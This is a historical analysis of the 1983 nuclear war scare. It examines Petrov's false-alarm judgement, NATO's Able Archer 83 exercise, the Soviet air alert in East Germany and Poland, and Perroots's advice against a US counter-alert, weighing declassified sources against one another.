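Andropov's earlier career gives some support to this view. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive, he told the KGB that its main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. A leader who had spent years looking for signs of an attack might have believed a warning that his own officers had confirmed. His illness might also have made him more dependent on Ustinov and Ogarkov, who were also deeply suspicious of Washington. This does not prove that the three men would have launched, but they would have had little time to talk each other out of it.

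Oleg Kalugin, a former head of foreign counter-intelligence at the KGB, feared that a confirmed warning might persuade Soviet leaders that the Americans were likely to attack and that it was better to attack first. In that case the warning could have led to a Soviet attack even after the thirty minutes had passed without an explosion.

A false alarm could also have left Soviet forces at higher readiness. According to the 2001 chapter, a government that puts its nuclear forces on high alert may appear willing to use them, which might lead the other side to raise its own alert. In practice, the Soviet Union had raised the readiness of its nuclear forces only a few times and on a limited scale, and American intelligence had not noticed.

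### Why a launch was unlikely

To launch because of this alarm, Soviet leaders would have had to act on satellite data before the radars could check it, or go ahead after the radars had found nothing. Neither would have made much sense. Even under launch on warning, they lost little by waiting until the fifteenth minute, because they could still launch their missiles until about the twenty-third.

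However, a lack of radar detections would have been less reassuring after a warning of five missiles than after a warning of a thousand. In his history of the warning system, Podvig argues that its main task was to detect an attack large enough to threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, and that it did not have to catch isolated launches. A nervous officer could have argued that the old radars had missed a few warheads.

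Soviet leaders did not need to respond quickly to such a small attack. Five missiles could have destroyed only a tiny part of the Soviet arsenal, which had thousands of weapons ready at short notice. According to a Soviet document that Podvig cites, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers were expected to survive a full attack, and those survivors were to destroy 80 targets in the United States. Citing an interview with Gennady Khromov about the history of the Soviet strategic forces, he adds that the leaders might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear explosion, because they might have thought it was an accident.

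Soviet officers had dealt with serious false alarms before. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the east of the country ran the combat computer in training mode to demonstrate the system to a senior party official. He had not told his superiors, and a simulated Chinese missile attack appeared as a real one at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. In March 1979, the system registered the trajectory of an American missile, which operators used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm triggered the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

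The 1978 case is a useful comparison because the warning came from a radar station, which officers were supposed to trust more than the new satellites. Their checks took so long that the early-warning army called off the alarm only about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. If Soviet missiles needed as long as Minuteman to get clear, a government that relied on launch on warning would already have had to decide whether to launch. Nobody launched, which fits Podvig's view that Soviet leaders did not plan to act on a warning alone, although a Chinese attack may also have seemed less likely in 1978 than an American one did in 1983.

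### What did Petrov's judgement add?

Several safeguards stood between Petrov and a launch, and some have better support than others.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it applied in 1983 | How it could have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Three higher command posts | Strong: several accounts describe the chain | Officers might all trust the same faulty data |
| Preliminary command from the leaders | Fairly strong: Podvig and the 2001 chapter both describe it | Leaders might issue it as a precaution |
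| Radar confirmation | Moderate: the 2001 chapter and PIR Center describe it, but neither cites a document from 1983 | Radars might miss a small attack, or give a false alarm of their own |
| Waiting for nuclear explosions | Disputed: Podvig's account conflicts with the 2001 chapter | Leaders might change the policy under pressure |

Until the radars could help, the three higher command posts would all have been judging the same satellite data, along with Petrov's verdict, so they would not have been three independent checks. Suppose each post had a 1 in 10 chance of accepting a false alarm as real. If they judged independently, the chance of all three accepting it would be 1 in 1,000. If the officers at the next two posts simply followed the first, the chance would be close to 1 in 10. Petrov's confirmation would also have raised the chance that the first post accepted the alarm.

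Petrov had worked on the software, and his report gave the higher command posts a reason to doubt the computer about ten minutes before the radars could provide one. Without it, they would have had no explanation for the alarm, and if he had confirmed the alarm instead, they would have had an experienced officer's word that the computer was right.

Podvig concludes that the higher command posts would probably have recognised the alarm as false even if Petrov had confirmed it. He finds no evidence that the General Staff was considering acting on the alarm, and argues that it could at most have led to the preliminary command. That would still have been dangerous, because Soviet forces would have become physically able to launch while Andropov, Ustinov and Ogarkov waited to learn whether the missiles existed. Petrov probably did not stop an imminent launch, but he made it much less likely that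 the three leaders would have to decide whether to order one.

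## What did NATO rehearse in Able Archer 83, and what did Soviet forces do?

Able Archer came at the end of a months-long series of exercises that NATO ran each autumn. The 1983 series, Autumn Forge 83, moved large numbers of troops around Western Europe. Able Archer itself was a command-post exercise, carried out by headquarters and communications staff with few or no troops in the field. The Nuclear Museum quotes Gregory Pedlow, the historian at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, as saying that its main purpose was to rehearse how staffs would switch from conventional weapons to nuclear and other unconventional ones. Headquarters from Turkey to England took part.

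The staff in Able Archer practised the exchange of messages needed to use nuclear weapons, from the first request to the last order. NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, could not use the weapons on his own authority. He had to ask for permission, the governments had to consult each other, and their answer had to reach the units that would fire, in coded messages they could verify.

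### The war between Blue and Orange

In the exercise scenario, NATO was "Blue" and the Warsaw Pact was "Orange". The scenario began with a change of leadership in Moscow in February 1983 and growing unrest in Eastern Europe. Yugoslavia asked the West for economic and military aid, and Orange invaded it. Orange troops crossed into Finland on 3 November, invaded Norway the next day, and then attacked along the whole West German border. Raids on British airfields destroyed some aircraft and disrupted American B-52 bomber and tanker operations. According to Pedlow, Orange began using chemical weapons on 6 November.

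Pedlow gave a summary of this scenario to the National Security Archive. The other main source is an after-action report dated 1 December 1983 by the US Air Force's Seventh Air Division, based at Ramstein in West Germany. The Archive obtained and published the report.

According to Pedlow, the first three days of the war were written background rather than played, so that the staff could begin with NATO already losing ground. Play started on Monday 7 November, when the supreme commander asked for political guidance on nuclear weapons. On the morning of 8 November he requested "initial limited use" against fixed targets NATO had already selected. He received permission that evening, and NATO simulated firing the weapons on the morning of 9 November.

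Orange kept advancing, and late on 9 November the supreme commander asked to use more nuclear weapons. He received approval on the afternoon of the 10th. The second round of strikes followed on the morning of the 11th, and the exercise ended.

The first strike therefore came about a day after the request, and the second about a day and a half after. This was much closer to the situation in which Soviet forces, in their own exercises, fired first. It was very different from the attack Soviet planners feared most, a sudden strike on their command posts with a few minutes' warning. An enemy who had mistaken the messages of 8 November for real ones would have had about twenty-four hours to strike first.

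Soviet officers did not necessarily see NATO's exercises as following this slow pattern. In a review of the 1983 exercises for the General Staff's journal, Colonel L. V. Levadov wrote that NATO had in some cases rehearsed conventional attacks after a massive nuclear strike. In Able Archer 83, the conventional war came first, and the first nuclear strikes were limited. The National Security Archive has published extracts from Levadov's review.

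### When did the exercise begin?

Published starting dates for Able Archer 83 differ by up to five days. The after-action report gives 7–11 November. In a January 1989 memorandum, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume IV* (2021), Perroots recalled that the exercise started on the morning of 3 November. A British intelligence report of March 1984, quoted in the same volume, gives 2–11 November.

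In *War Scare*, an exchange of letters in a strategy journal, Jones and Barrass (2017) disagreed about these dates. Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, thinks the early dates come from the backstory in the exercise script. Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, accepts that the nuclear-release part began on 7 November but finds 2–11 November more helpful, because the Soviet General Staff had picked 2 November for some of its forces to go on higher alert. That is a good reason to remember 2 November as a date in the Soviet response, rather than as the start of the exercise.

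The after-action report is the most reliable source here, because an air force unit wrote it within three weeks of the exercise, while Perroots wrote more than five years later. But the earlier dates may have some basis. Both the British report and the later study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board mention "pre-exercise communications" that raised NATO's forces, on paper, through several stages of alert. If staffs sent those messages before 7 November, anyone listening would have heard activity before the official start. Neither document dates the messages, and Pedlow treats everything before the 7th as part of the written scenario.

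According to the PFIAB report, the Soviet side evidently expected the exercise to fall between 3 and 11 November. Soviet intelligence had tip-offs, and NATO had also announced the exercise. The Soviet alert in East Germany began on the evening of 2 November and was over by 11 November, matching the expected period almost exactly.

It also began more than four days before NATO's first simulated request for nuclear weapons, so it cannot have been a reaction to that request. This suggests that Soviet commanders had planned it as a precaution, though they could have done so out of either habit or fear.

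### What NATO changed in 1983

Much about Able Archer 83 was routine. NATO held the exercise every year, and Soviet intelligence always listened in. Perroots remembered the 1983 exercise as benign, with a scenario NATO had deliberately chosen to be uncontroversial. He also knew that Soviet listeners had long collected NATO's practice "emergency action messages", the coded orders that would release nuclear weapons in a war.

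The British report, written only four months after the 1983 exercise, compares it with earlier ones and is the best evidence of what was new. According to the State Department's extract, NATO had "substantially changed" its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. Headquarters also sent more of the messages down to subordinate units.

Eavesdroppers who cannot read a coded message have to compare its length, layout, timing and route with those of earlier messages, so a change of format matters to them. Several years of practice messages would have taught Soviet operators what an Able Archer message looked like. The change of format in 1983 made that experience less useful, because an unfamiliar message could have been a new exercise format or something else.

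NATO had also prepared its staff for the change. Jones cites the programme of a course at the NATO School in Oberammergau, Bavaria, from 17 to 21 October, and writes that more than 50 officers trained there in the new release procedures. A listener who learned of the course could have taken it as evidence for either explanation.

The other clear novelty was the simulated rise in alert. In earlier years NATO's forces began the exercise at General Alert, the highest stage, but in 1983 they began at normal readiness and moved up through the intermediate stages to General Alert. A rise through the stages looks more like preparation for a real war than a sudden jump to full alert, which is fairly obviously part of an exercise. Perroots recalled that the play went straight to "State Orange", one of NATO's alert stages (unrelated to the enemy called Orange), so the climb may have been quick.

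The after-action report adds details that the National Security Archive regards as more provocative than usual. Commands moved from their "Permanent War Headquarters" to an "Alternate War Headquarters", as they might to survive an attack. The new release procedures included consultations with "cells" in Washington and London. People also made "slips of the tongue", calling B-52 flights "strikes", a word that implied nuclear weapons. The division considered these slips a "sensitive, political issue".

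The evidence that these details were new is weaker than the evidence for the message formats. The British analysts directly compared the exercise with previous ones, while the after-action report mainly describes a single exercise. There is also no evidence that anyone on the Soviet side overheard the slips.

### Dummy warheads, missiles in the woods and an airlift

Sources disagree about whether anything moved outside the headquarters. The British report describes Able Archer 83 as "entirely a Command Post Exercise as in previous years". The PFIAB report, six years later, criticised officials for describing it that way. The Board wrote that the exercise had included live mobilisation by some US forces in Europe. It had been told, for example, that some American aircraft had been used to practise handling nuclear warheads and had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic-looking dummy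 warheads.

Barrass objects that the Board gave no dates and relied on what somebody had told it. NATO's nuclear units held small drills of this kind throughout the year, so the aircraft with dummy warheads might have been part of a drill in a different week. He accepts that NATO headquarters may have used Able Archer to check lower-level units, possibly by having them load dummy bombs, but without any flights.

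The Perroots memorandum, which became public four years after this exchange, gives the Board's claim some support. Perroots recalled that during the exercise, bases including Ramstein held local tests called Salty Nation, in which crews simulated preparing combat aircraft for war. He did not mention dummy warheads, but his account places similar activity at American air bases that week. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes well beyond the evidence in stating that the dummies "fooled Soviet spies", since the Board reported only that the drill had taken place.

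Jones also quotes a US Air Force master sergeant who remembered Able Archer as a "full-blown Field Exercise". His unit had driven missiles and launchers without live warheads to sites in the woods around Ulm, Schwäbisch Gmünd and Heilbronn. Barrass replies that this account has no date either. Since the Pershing II had not yet arrived, the missiles would have been the older Pershing 1a, which could not reach the Soviet Union. He thinks Soviet planners would have attached little importance to them.

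On the whole, Barrass's argument is stronger. Able Archer 83 was mainly a headquarters exercise, and some drills at air bases probably ran alongside it. The missiles in the woods may have been part of the exercise, but nobody has produced a document showing they were there between 2 and 11 November.

The largest troop movement that writers associate with Able Archer 83 came earlier in the Autumn Forge 83 exercise series, when the United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists the airlift among the provocative new features of Able Archer 83, although it notes that the airlift took place during the wider series. The publishers of the after-action report place it in the conventional exercises that preceded Able Archer. The Nuclear Museum attributes an airlift of more than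 16,000 troops to one of these exercises, Reforger 83, in which American units practised reinforcing West Germany.

The airlift was not part of the nuclear rehearsal, but it could still have affected how Soviet officers saw the rehearsal. In early November 1983 they had just watched a large training manoeuvre, and in the Warsaw Pact's own exercises for countering a surprise attack, NATO always "jumped off" from such a manoeuvre before reaching full readiness.

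### Why the president did not take part

According to The World, the original plan for the exercise gave major roles to the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and President Reagan was also to take part.

In the usual account, Robert McFarlane, who had become Reagan's national security adviser in mid-October, rejected the president's involvement because he realised how it might look from Moscow. Soviet intelligence had orders to watch for something similar. In February the KGB had told its stations abroad that nuclear consultations within NATO were probably a stage of immediate preparation for an attack. If leaders had left their normal duties to take part in simulated consultations, Soviet intelligence would have had difficulty telling these from real ones.

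But McFarlane's later testimony does not fit this account well. When the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board interviewed him for its study, he was surprised to learn of Able Archer 83 and could not remember hearing about it. He may have forgotten, or he may have turned down a request for the president's time without learning the exercise's name. Someone else may also have made the decision. The evidence that the plan changed is stronger than the evidence about who changed it.

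### How the Soviet alert came to light

In earlier years the Soviet Union had responded to Able Archer by gathering more intelligence and raising readiness at a few garrisons. In 1983 it did far more, and even officials who disagreed about the danger largely agreed on this. The US Special National Intelligence Estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, but it recorded that air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on high alert "with readying of nuclear strike forces". Two senior CIA officials who answered Perroots in 1989 called the alert posture "abnormally high". The State Department's historians are cautious about Soviet motives, but they write in a note published by the National Security Archive that the Soviet military "unquestionably reacted" differently than to previous exercises.

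These sources agree, but they are less independent than they seem. Most of their information about the air alert came from intercepted communications, mainly through the National Security Agency. The Soviet military's records of that week remain closed. An error in the intercepts or their translation would therefore have passed into several of the later accounts.

Perroots's memorandum is the most detailed source. He cited two National Security Agency reports by date and time, one with its serial number, which suggests that he had records in front of him for those parts. The National Security Archive asked the CIA for the original memorandum, but the agency refused, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2024. The State Department then reissued its volume without the 15 pages that contained the memorandum, and the National Security Archive put copies of those pages online in November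 2025. None of this casts doubt on what Perroots wrote, but historians are working from a transcription.

The PFIAB report covers more ground, but censors have blacked out many of its details, sometimes in the middle of a sentence.

| Date | Soviet measure | Source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 October | Early preparations of an unknown kind | PFIAB report, mostly blacked out | Moderate |
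| From 1 November | Units from four Warsaw Pact countries concentrate on monitoring the exercise | PFIAB report | Fairly strong |
| 2 November, 8 p.m. in Germany | Fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany go on alert | Perroots, from an intercept report; the 1984 estimate agrees | Strong |
| About the same time | The 4th Air Army in Poland goes on alert and prepares nuclear weapons for use | Perroots, from an intercept report; the 1984 estimate agrees in part | Strong for the alert, weaker for how far the preparations went |
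| 4–10 November | Most flying stops | PFIAB report and Perroots | Strong |
| Around the exercise | More than 36 intelligence flights | PFIAB report | Fairly strong |
| No exact date | Helicopters carry nuclear weapons to the units that would use them | PFIAB report alone | Moderate |
| No exact date | Mobile missiles disperse | Later accounts | Weak |
| 11 November | The alert is over and training flights resume | PFIAB report | Fairly strong |

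The preparations of 20 October are the hardest to assess, because the Board's description of them is still secret. Perroots also noticed that in the same weeks, Soviet listening units that had covered Autumn Forge did not return to barracks as usual. They were still in the field when Able Archer approached.

### One squadron in each regiment

The order of 2 November applied to the Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany. Every division and regiment was to staff its command post around the clock with a larger team than usual. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and hold it at "readiness 3", able to take off within thirty minutes to "destroy first-line enemy targets". The aircraft were also to carry radar-jamming pods.

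Perroots calculated from the order that at least 108 fighter-bombers would have been on alert if it applied equally across East Germany. Later writers sometimes misreport this calculation as a count of aircraft that stood armed on the runways.

Perroots's evidence that the weapons were real came from one squadron, at Neuruppin, north-west of Berlin. The squadron asked to leave off the jamming pod because of an unexpected weight and balance problem, and apparently received permission. His air analysts concluded that the crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never loaded before, and that this must be a "warload", the weapons they would carry in a real war.

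The reasoning is sensible up to a point. An aircraft's centre of gravity has to stay within certain limits, and a squadron that had practised with a particular load would already have known whether it could carry the pod as well. The surprise therefore suggests that something about the load was unfamiliar, but the weapons could have been conventional bombs or rockets, and the unfamiliar part may have been the pod. Perroots did not write that the weapons at Neuruppin were nuclear, and one squadron's problem is weak evidence of what the others were carrying.

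### What "immediate use" meant in Poland

The evidence of nuclear preparations is stronger for the 4th Air Army, the Soviet air force in Poland. According to a National Security Agency report of 2 December 1983, which Perroots quoted, Marshal Kutakhov, the head of the Soviet Air Forces, had ordered an alert of all 4th Air Army units that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The Americans received this information a month late because it came from a sensitive source that did not report in anything like real time.

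Kutakhov's involvement shows that the alert was ordered from above the local level. Barrass attributes the choice of date to the General Staff, which would put the decision higher still. Neither account shows that Andropov or Ustinov had approved the alert.

The word "preparations" in the passage Perroots quoted could mean anything from checking the paperwork to hanging a bomb under a wing, so it does not confirm the claim in some retellings that Soviet crews in Poland loaded nuclear warheads onto their bombers. The 4th Air Army had recently been practising the steps between those two. According to the PFIAB report, an October directive ordered it to review how long it took to prepare nuclear weapons for transport, move them from storage to the aircraft and hand them over to the crews. The directive allowed 25 minutes to load one weapon and 40 minutes to load two. Marshal Ogarkov inspected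 the army that month, and its crews apparently rehearsed the new procedures for him.

Those times roughly indicate what a thirty-minute alert would have required. A crew could load a single weapon from beside the aircraft in 25 minutes and have five minutes left to get ready. Two weapons would have taken 40 minutes, so at least one would have had to be on board already. If the weapons were still in a storage site some distance away, the crew could not have met the deadline. An air army could therefore have been ready for "immediate use" with its bombs on the airfield but not yet on its aircraft.

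The Board listed the movement of nuclear weapons by helicopter, from storage sites to the units that would use them, among the measures taken during the alerts. These flights matter because they would have removed the slowest step. But the Board's list does not identify the units or the number of weapons, its source is secret, and Perroots did not mention the flights. Some of this activity may also have been only practice, since the October directive had just set new time limits for the air army to move its weapons.

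The Board called the alerts "highly unusual" and did not think practice explained them. It believed they probably involved activity that American intelligence had previously seen only in crises. The words identifying this activity are blacked out. The end of a sentence stating that about a third of Soviet Air Force units took similar measures is also blacked out, so it is unclear whether the Board meant a third of the whole air force or a third of the units in some region.

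### An air force that stopped flying

From 4 to 10 November, the Soviet air units suspended all flights except intelligence-gathering ones. The Board thought this standdown was probably meant to have as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Aircraft on the ground can be kept armed and ready, but after a training flight they need fuel, checks and often repairs.

Perroots dated the halt slightly earlier. He wrote that the alert began after nightfall on Wednesday 2 November and that there was no flying on the Thursday or the Friday. Three of the seven days that the Board gives were a weekend and the Monday public holiday for the anniversary of the Revolution, when Soviet pilots would have flown little in any year. The evidence for an unusual standdown is therefore at most four weekdays without flying, together with Perroots's statement that commanders had ordered it in secret.

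Around 9 November, American reconnaissance photographs showed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on air defence alert at a base in East Germany. This alert prepares fighters to intercept incoming aircraft, so it is consistent with Soviet forces thinking they might be attacked. The fighter-bombers had targets on NATO's side and could have been used either to respond to an attack or to pre-empt one.

Soviet intelligence flights, by contrast, increased. The PFIAB report counts more than 36, well above the number for earlier Able Archers, including missions by long-range and naval aircraft over the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents Seas. The Board thought the aircraft were probably looking for American warships moving forward. A fleet at sea is hard to simulate from a headquarters in Belgium, so the flights were a practical way to check whether the exercise was cover for a real operation.

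### Did Soviet missiles move as well?

Accounts that appeared long afterwards describe an alert that extended well beyond the air force. In one, about 75 mobile intermediate-range missiles, which could strike Western Europe within minutes, left their bases for camouflaged positions in the countryside. In another, a former Soviet naval officer recalled that his submarine went to "battle stations" under the Arctic ice. These accounts rest on recollection, and the declassified American documents do not confirm them.

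The 1984 estimate took the opposite view, arguing that by "confining heightened readiness to selected air units" Moscow had shown that it did not expect an attack. That argument depends on the rest of the Soviet forces having stayed at normal readiness. The Board found it flawed because analysts had assumed that a unit's readiness had not changed when they had no positive information about it.

This assumption was particularly risky for mobile missiles. According to the National Security Agency's history, quoted by the National Security Archive, American overhead photography caught the SS-20 only in "an occasional lucky accident". The lack of photographs of missiles in the woods is therefore little evidence that none were there.

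A full mobilisation, with hundreds of thousands of men and their trains, trucks and fuel, is much harder to miss than a few dozen launchers. American intelligence found no sign of the large build-up of ground forces that most analysts expected to see before a Soviet attack on NATO. The Board still doubted that American intelligence would have detected all the signs it was counting on, because the Soviet Union had improved the security of its communications and its procedures for mobilising in secret.

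## Why did US air forces in Europe not raise their alert?

US air forces in Europe stayed at their normal alert level because their intelligence chief, Leonard Perroots, thought there was too little evidence to raise it, and their commander, General Billy Minter, did not overrule him. Minter had "discretionary authority" to raise the alert, according to two CIA officials who later reviewed the episode. Many retellings leave him out. The National Security Archive (2015), for example, attributes the decision to Perroots, who only advised Minter.

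Perroots described what happened in a January 1989 memorandum, written when he was retiring as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the war scare prints the memorandum and the CIA officials' reply. The memorandum is the best evidence of what he and Minter said to each other, but Perroots wrote it more than five years later, and the note includes no account from Minter.

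### What Perroots told Minter

Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on alert on the evening of Wednesday 2 November. The National Security Agency reported this fifty hours later, and Perroots read the report on the morning of Saturday 5 November. He discussed it with his air analysts and then told Minter that there was unusual activity in East Germany, probably in reaction to Able Archer.

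Minter asked whether they should "increase the real force generation". Generating forces means preparing aircraft for combat, for example by fuelling and arming them. The word "real" distinguished this from the drill already under way, in which crews at Ramstein, the headquarters base in West Germany, and at other bases were simulating these preparations. Perroots replied that they would watch the situation carefully, but there was "insufficient evidence to justify increasing our real alert posture".

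The memorandum does not date this conversation. It suggests that Perroots went to Minter on 5 November, but he also recalled that NATO was by then simulating State Orange, one of its higher alert stages, and the exercise itself did not begin until 7 November. Either staffs had sent messages raising the simulated alert before the exercise began, or the two men spoke a few days later than most accounts assume. A later date would put the conversation closer to NATO's simulated request for nuclear weapons on 8 November, when real American preparations would have looked most alarming.

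Perroots had good reasons to stay calm. He remembered no unusual tension in Europe that week, and he was used to the Soviets monitoring this exercise closely. The delay in reporting was also mildly reassuring, though he did not mention this. By the time he read about the Soviet aircraft alert, it had lasted two and a half days without an attack.

### Was he trying to prevent a spiral?

Brian Morra, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, wrote in a 2022 article for Air & Space Forces Magazine that Minter considered a "reciprocal nuclear alert" and that Perroots advised against it for fear of inflaming the situation. According to Morra, Perroots also urged his superiors to finish the exercise as if nothing unusual were happening. In an interview for *Closer than Cuba* (2026), from the International Spy Museum's podcast SpyCast, Morra said Perroots had warned that matching the Soviet alert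 would start both sides up an "escalatory ladder". Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) likewise credits Perroots with interpreting the Soviet moves correctly and stopping a possible "deadly escalation".

Morra's unit in Washington supplied analysis to Perroots's staff, so Morra may know things that are not in the memorandum. He has also written a novel about the events and does not claim to have heard the conversation.

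The memorandum is the better guide to Perroots's reasons. In it he gave only one, the lack of evidence. He was trying to persuade senior officials that the episode had been dangerous, so he would probably have mentioned a fear of provoking the Soviet Union if that had held him back in 1983. He also did not describe the alert that Minter had in mind as nuclear. He admitted that, had he known what he found out later, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given". He would have had less reason for doubt if he had already believed that an American alert could set off a spiral.

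### What he found out later

| When Perroots learned it | What he learned |
|---|---|
| 5 November 1983 | Fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had been on alert since 2 November, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment |
| Soon afterwards, perhaps before he spoke to Minter | A squadron at Neuruppin seemed to be loading weapons in a combination it had never used |
| About 9 November | Photographs showed armed MiG-23 fighters on air defence alert in East Germany |
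| December 1983 | The 4th Air Army in Poland had also been on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons" |
| Autumn 1985 | The KGB had been looking for signs of a Western attack and suspected that Able Archer might be the cover for one |

The December report reached Perroots about three weeks after the alert had ended. He wrote that, together with the November report, it presented a "much more ominous picture". It showed that the alert covered Soviet air forces in two countries, that the head of the Soviet Air Forces had ordered it, and that it involved nuclear weapons. If Perroots had known all this when Minter asked his question, he could reasonably have recommended arming American aircraft so that a surprise attack would not catch them unprepared on the ground.

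The information from 1985 came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had secretly worked for British intelligence and escaped to Britain that July. He gave Western intelligence an account of RYaN. According to Perroots, Gordievsky reported that KGB officers in Moscow had decided by March 1983 that Able Archer would be excellent cover for an attack. Analysts there also expected the West to strike from State Orange, the stage NATO was simulating when Minter asked about a real alert.

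Of the two later reports, the December one made Soviet forces look more threatening, which was a reason to prepare. The other, from Gordievsky, suggested that the Soviets might be frightened, in which case American preparations could have made things worse.

Perroots himself pointed out limits in Gordievsky's evidence. Gordievsky knew nothing about the military alert, never believed that the West was about to attack, and thought the panic in Moscow might have been a political ploy.

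### Why the formal warning came a week late

The US military relied on officers like Perroots to notice trouble, but it also had an indications and warning system. Its analysts watched for a set of signs that an enemy might be preparing for war and raised a formal warning condition when they found one. Perroots wrote that this system never reflected the Soviet alert. He called that "equally ominous in its own way".

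Secrecy was part of the cause. The most sensitive intercepts were labeled Gamma, and the US military restricted who could receive them. The Tactical Fusion Center at Börfink in West Germany, which combined intelligence from different sources, did not receive Gamma reports electronically, so the restrictions kept this information from the analysts who were supposed to raise the warning. Perroots does not say outright that the November report was Gamma, but his explanation makes sense only if it was. He later had such reports sent to Börfink.

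The other main sign was a halt in Soviet flying, which ran into a weekend and then the Revolution holiday. Analysts could find an innocent explanation for each quiet day, so the halt did not seem unusual until the holiday was over. Perroots thought that holding the exercise so close to the holiday created "a warning problem that can never be solved", and he suggested moving the exercise.

Analysts raised a warning condition on about 9 November because of the photographs of armed MiG-23s. According to Perroots, the standdown had lasted a week by then. NATO simulated its first nuclear strikes on the morning of the same day, and two days later the Soviet alert was over.

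The CIA officials give a different account in their reply. They write that the Defense Department's warning system did show Soviet air units in Poland and East Germany at a high state of alert, and that Perroots advised against an American alert "despite the evidence of his own warning system". If they are right, he overruled a formal warning, and his advice was bolder than he claimed.

Perroots's version is more convincing. He worked in the theatre, he explained exactly how the information failed to arrive, and the reply acknowledges problems in processing and distributing intelligence. The reply also treats the alert in Poland as detected by the warning system, although Perroots learned of it only in December. Censors removed a few words from the middle of the key sentence, which may have included a date or a qualification that would reconcile the two accounts.

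Washington gave the commanders little help interpreting the Soviet response. The intelligence agencies paid it little attention in November 1983, and the first national assessment came in May 1984. Perroots spent the six months after the exercise "on a soapbox", as he put it, raising the matter with anyone who had the right clearance. He found that decision-makers struggled to believe such a "benign" exercise could have provoked a serious reaction.

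### "Fortuitous, if ill-informed"

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board began its review after receiving Perroots's memorandum. In passages that the State Department reprinted, the Board wrote that he had made his recommendation "in ignorance" and called it "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Nobody had told the officers involved what unusual Soviet behaviour might mean. The Board thought that they had reduced the risk by doing nothing, but had "acted correctly out of instinct, not informed guidance".

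The criticism of Washington seems fair, but Perroots relied on more than instinct. He had read the available report, discussed it with specialists, worked out the probable cause and recommended watching for further signs. Most evidence still supports his explanation that the Soviet alert was a reaction to the exercise. In November 1983 he had no way of knowing how far the nuclear preparations went or how frightened some people in Moscow might be.

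The CIA officials called it a "paradox" that Perroots believed he had made "a correct judgment, but for the wrong reasons". They considered this an old problem in intelligence warning, with no solution. Officers have to give advice quickly from incomplete information, which sometimes supports the right choice by accident.

The CIA officials' reply also contains the much-quoted warning that another officer in the same position might recommend an American alert with "serious escalatory consequences". The reply attributes this worry to Perroots, although the National Security Archive presents it as the CIA's own conclusion. In the published memorandum, Perroots only asks what might have happened if the United States had begun to prepare its forces. He may have put the point more directly in another document, since the CIA officials mention an enclosure and the U.S. District Court for the District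 of Columbia's opinion in *National Security Archive v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2022) mentions a cover letter.

The officials wrote that the memorandum contained nothing to change the agencies' earlier strategic judgements about Soviet intentions. They considered the danger of escalation serious enough to report, but treated the episode as a failure to support commanders in the field rather than as evidence that war had been close.

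### How an American alert might have led to war

Perroots feared a spiral in which each side took precautions that the other mistook for preparations to attack, but only its first three steps happened.

| Step | Did it happen? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| NATO staffs simulate a rise in alert | Yes | Strong: British and American documents describe it |
| Soviet air units arm some of their aircraft | Yes | Strong for the alert, disputed for the motive |
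| The US commander learns of the Soviet alert and considers raising his own | Yes | Strong: the memorandum and the CIA reply agree |
| US air forces arm more aircraft as a precaution | No | Minter had the authority and asked about it |
| Soviet intelligence notices | No | Likely, because Soviet units were monitoring the exercise closely |
| Moscow concludes that NATO is preparing to attack | No | Some support from Gordievsky, but second-hand |
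| Soviet missile forces join the alert, and Washington responds | No | Conjecture |
| One side strikes first | No | Soviet doctrine favoured pre-emption, but no known record shows leaders considering it that week |

Soviet listeners would probably have noticed a real American alert, but they might have found it hard to distinguish from the exercise. Crews at several bases were already simulating the preparation of combat aircraft, and the first stages of a real alert might have looked much the same from outside. Soviet observers could therefore have missed the change, or already have mistaken the drill for real preparations.

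Arming the aircraft would also have made the exercise harder to distinguish from preparation for war. Messages about a nuclear release could fit either, and one way to tell which was to check what the real forces were doing. As long as American combat aircraft were not preparing for war in large numbers, a Soviet analyst could argue that the messages were practice. That argument would have been much weaker if the aircraft had been arming while the messages described State Orange.

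The CIA officials' reply supports the next step in the argument. It describes a Soviet concern that the West might attack without warning at a vulnerable moment, which would force Moscow to consider pre-empting "at the first sign of US preparations for a nuclear strike". The officials were summarising the fears of some Soviet leaders, and censors have removed what may be the source. Even so, the passage is notable because the officials were sceptical of talk of imminent war, yet described the mechanism that worried Perroots.

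The available evidence on the final step concerns Soviet doctrine rather than leaders' actual decisions. A CIA study that the National Security Archive published in 2025 found that Soviet military thinking had "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale". It added that the Pershing II gave Soviet leaders another reason to strike first once they judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. However, the first of those missiles arrived only after Able Archer had ended, and leaders would still have had to order a strike. Morra told SpyCast that Marshal Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, seems to have calmed Andropov and argued for waiting, but he did not name his evidence and noted that most of the records remain secret.

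For an American alert to lead to war, four more things had to happen: Soviet intelligence had to notice, Moscow had to expect an attack, both sides had to widen their alerts, and one side had to strike. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of war would have been 1 in 16. If each had a 1 in 10 chance, it would have been 1 in 10,000. Nobody has good enough evidence to choose between these figures. Perroots himself did not know how close war had been, or whether it had been possible at all.

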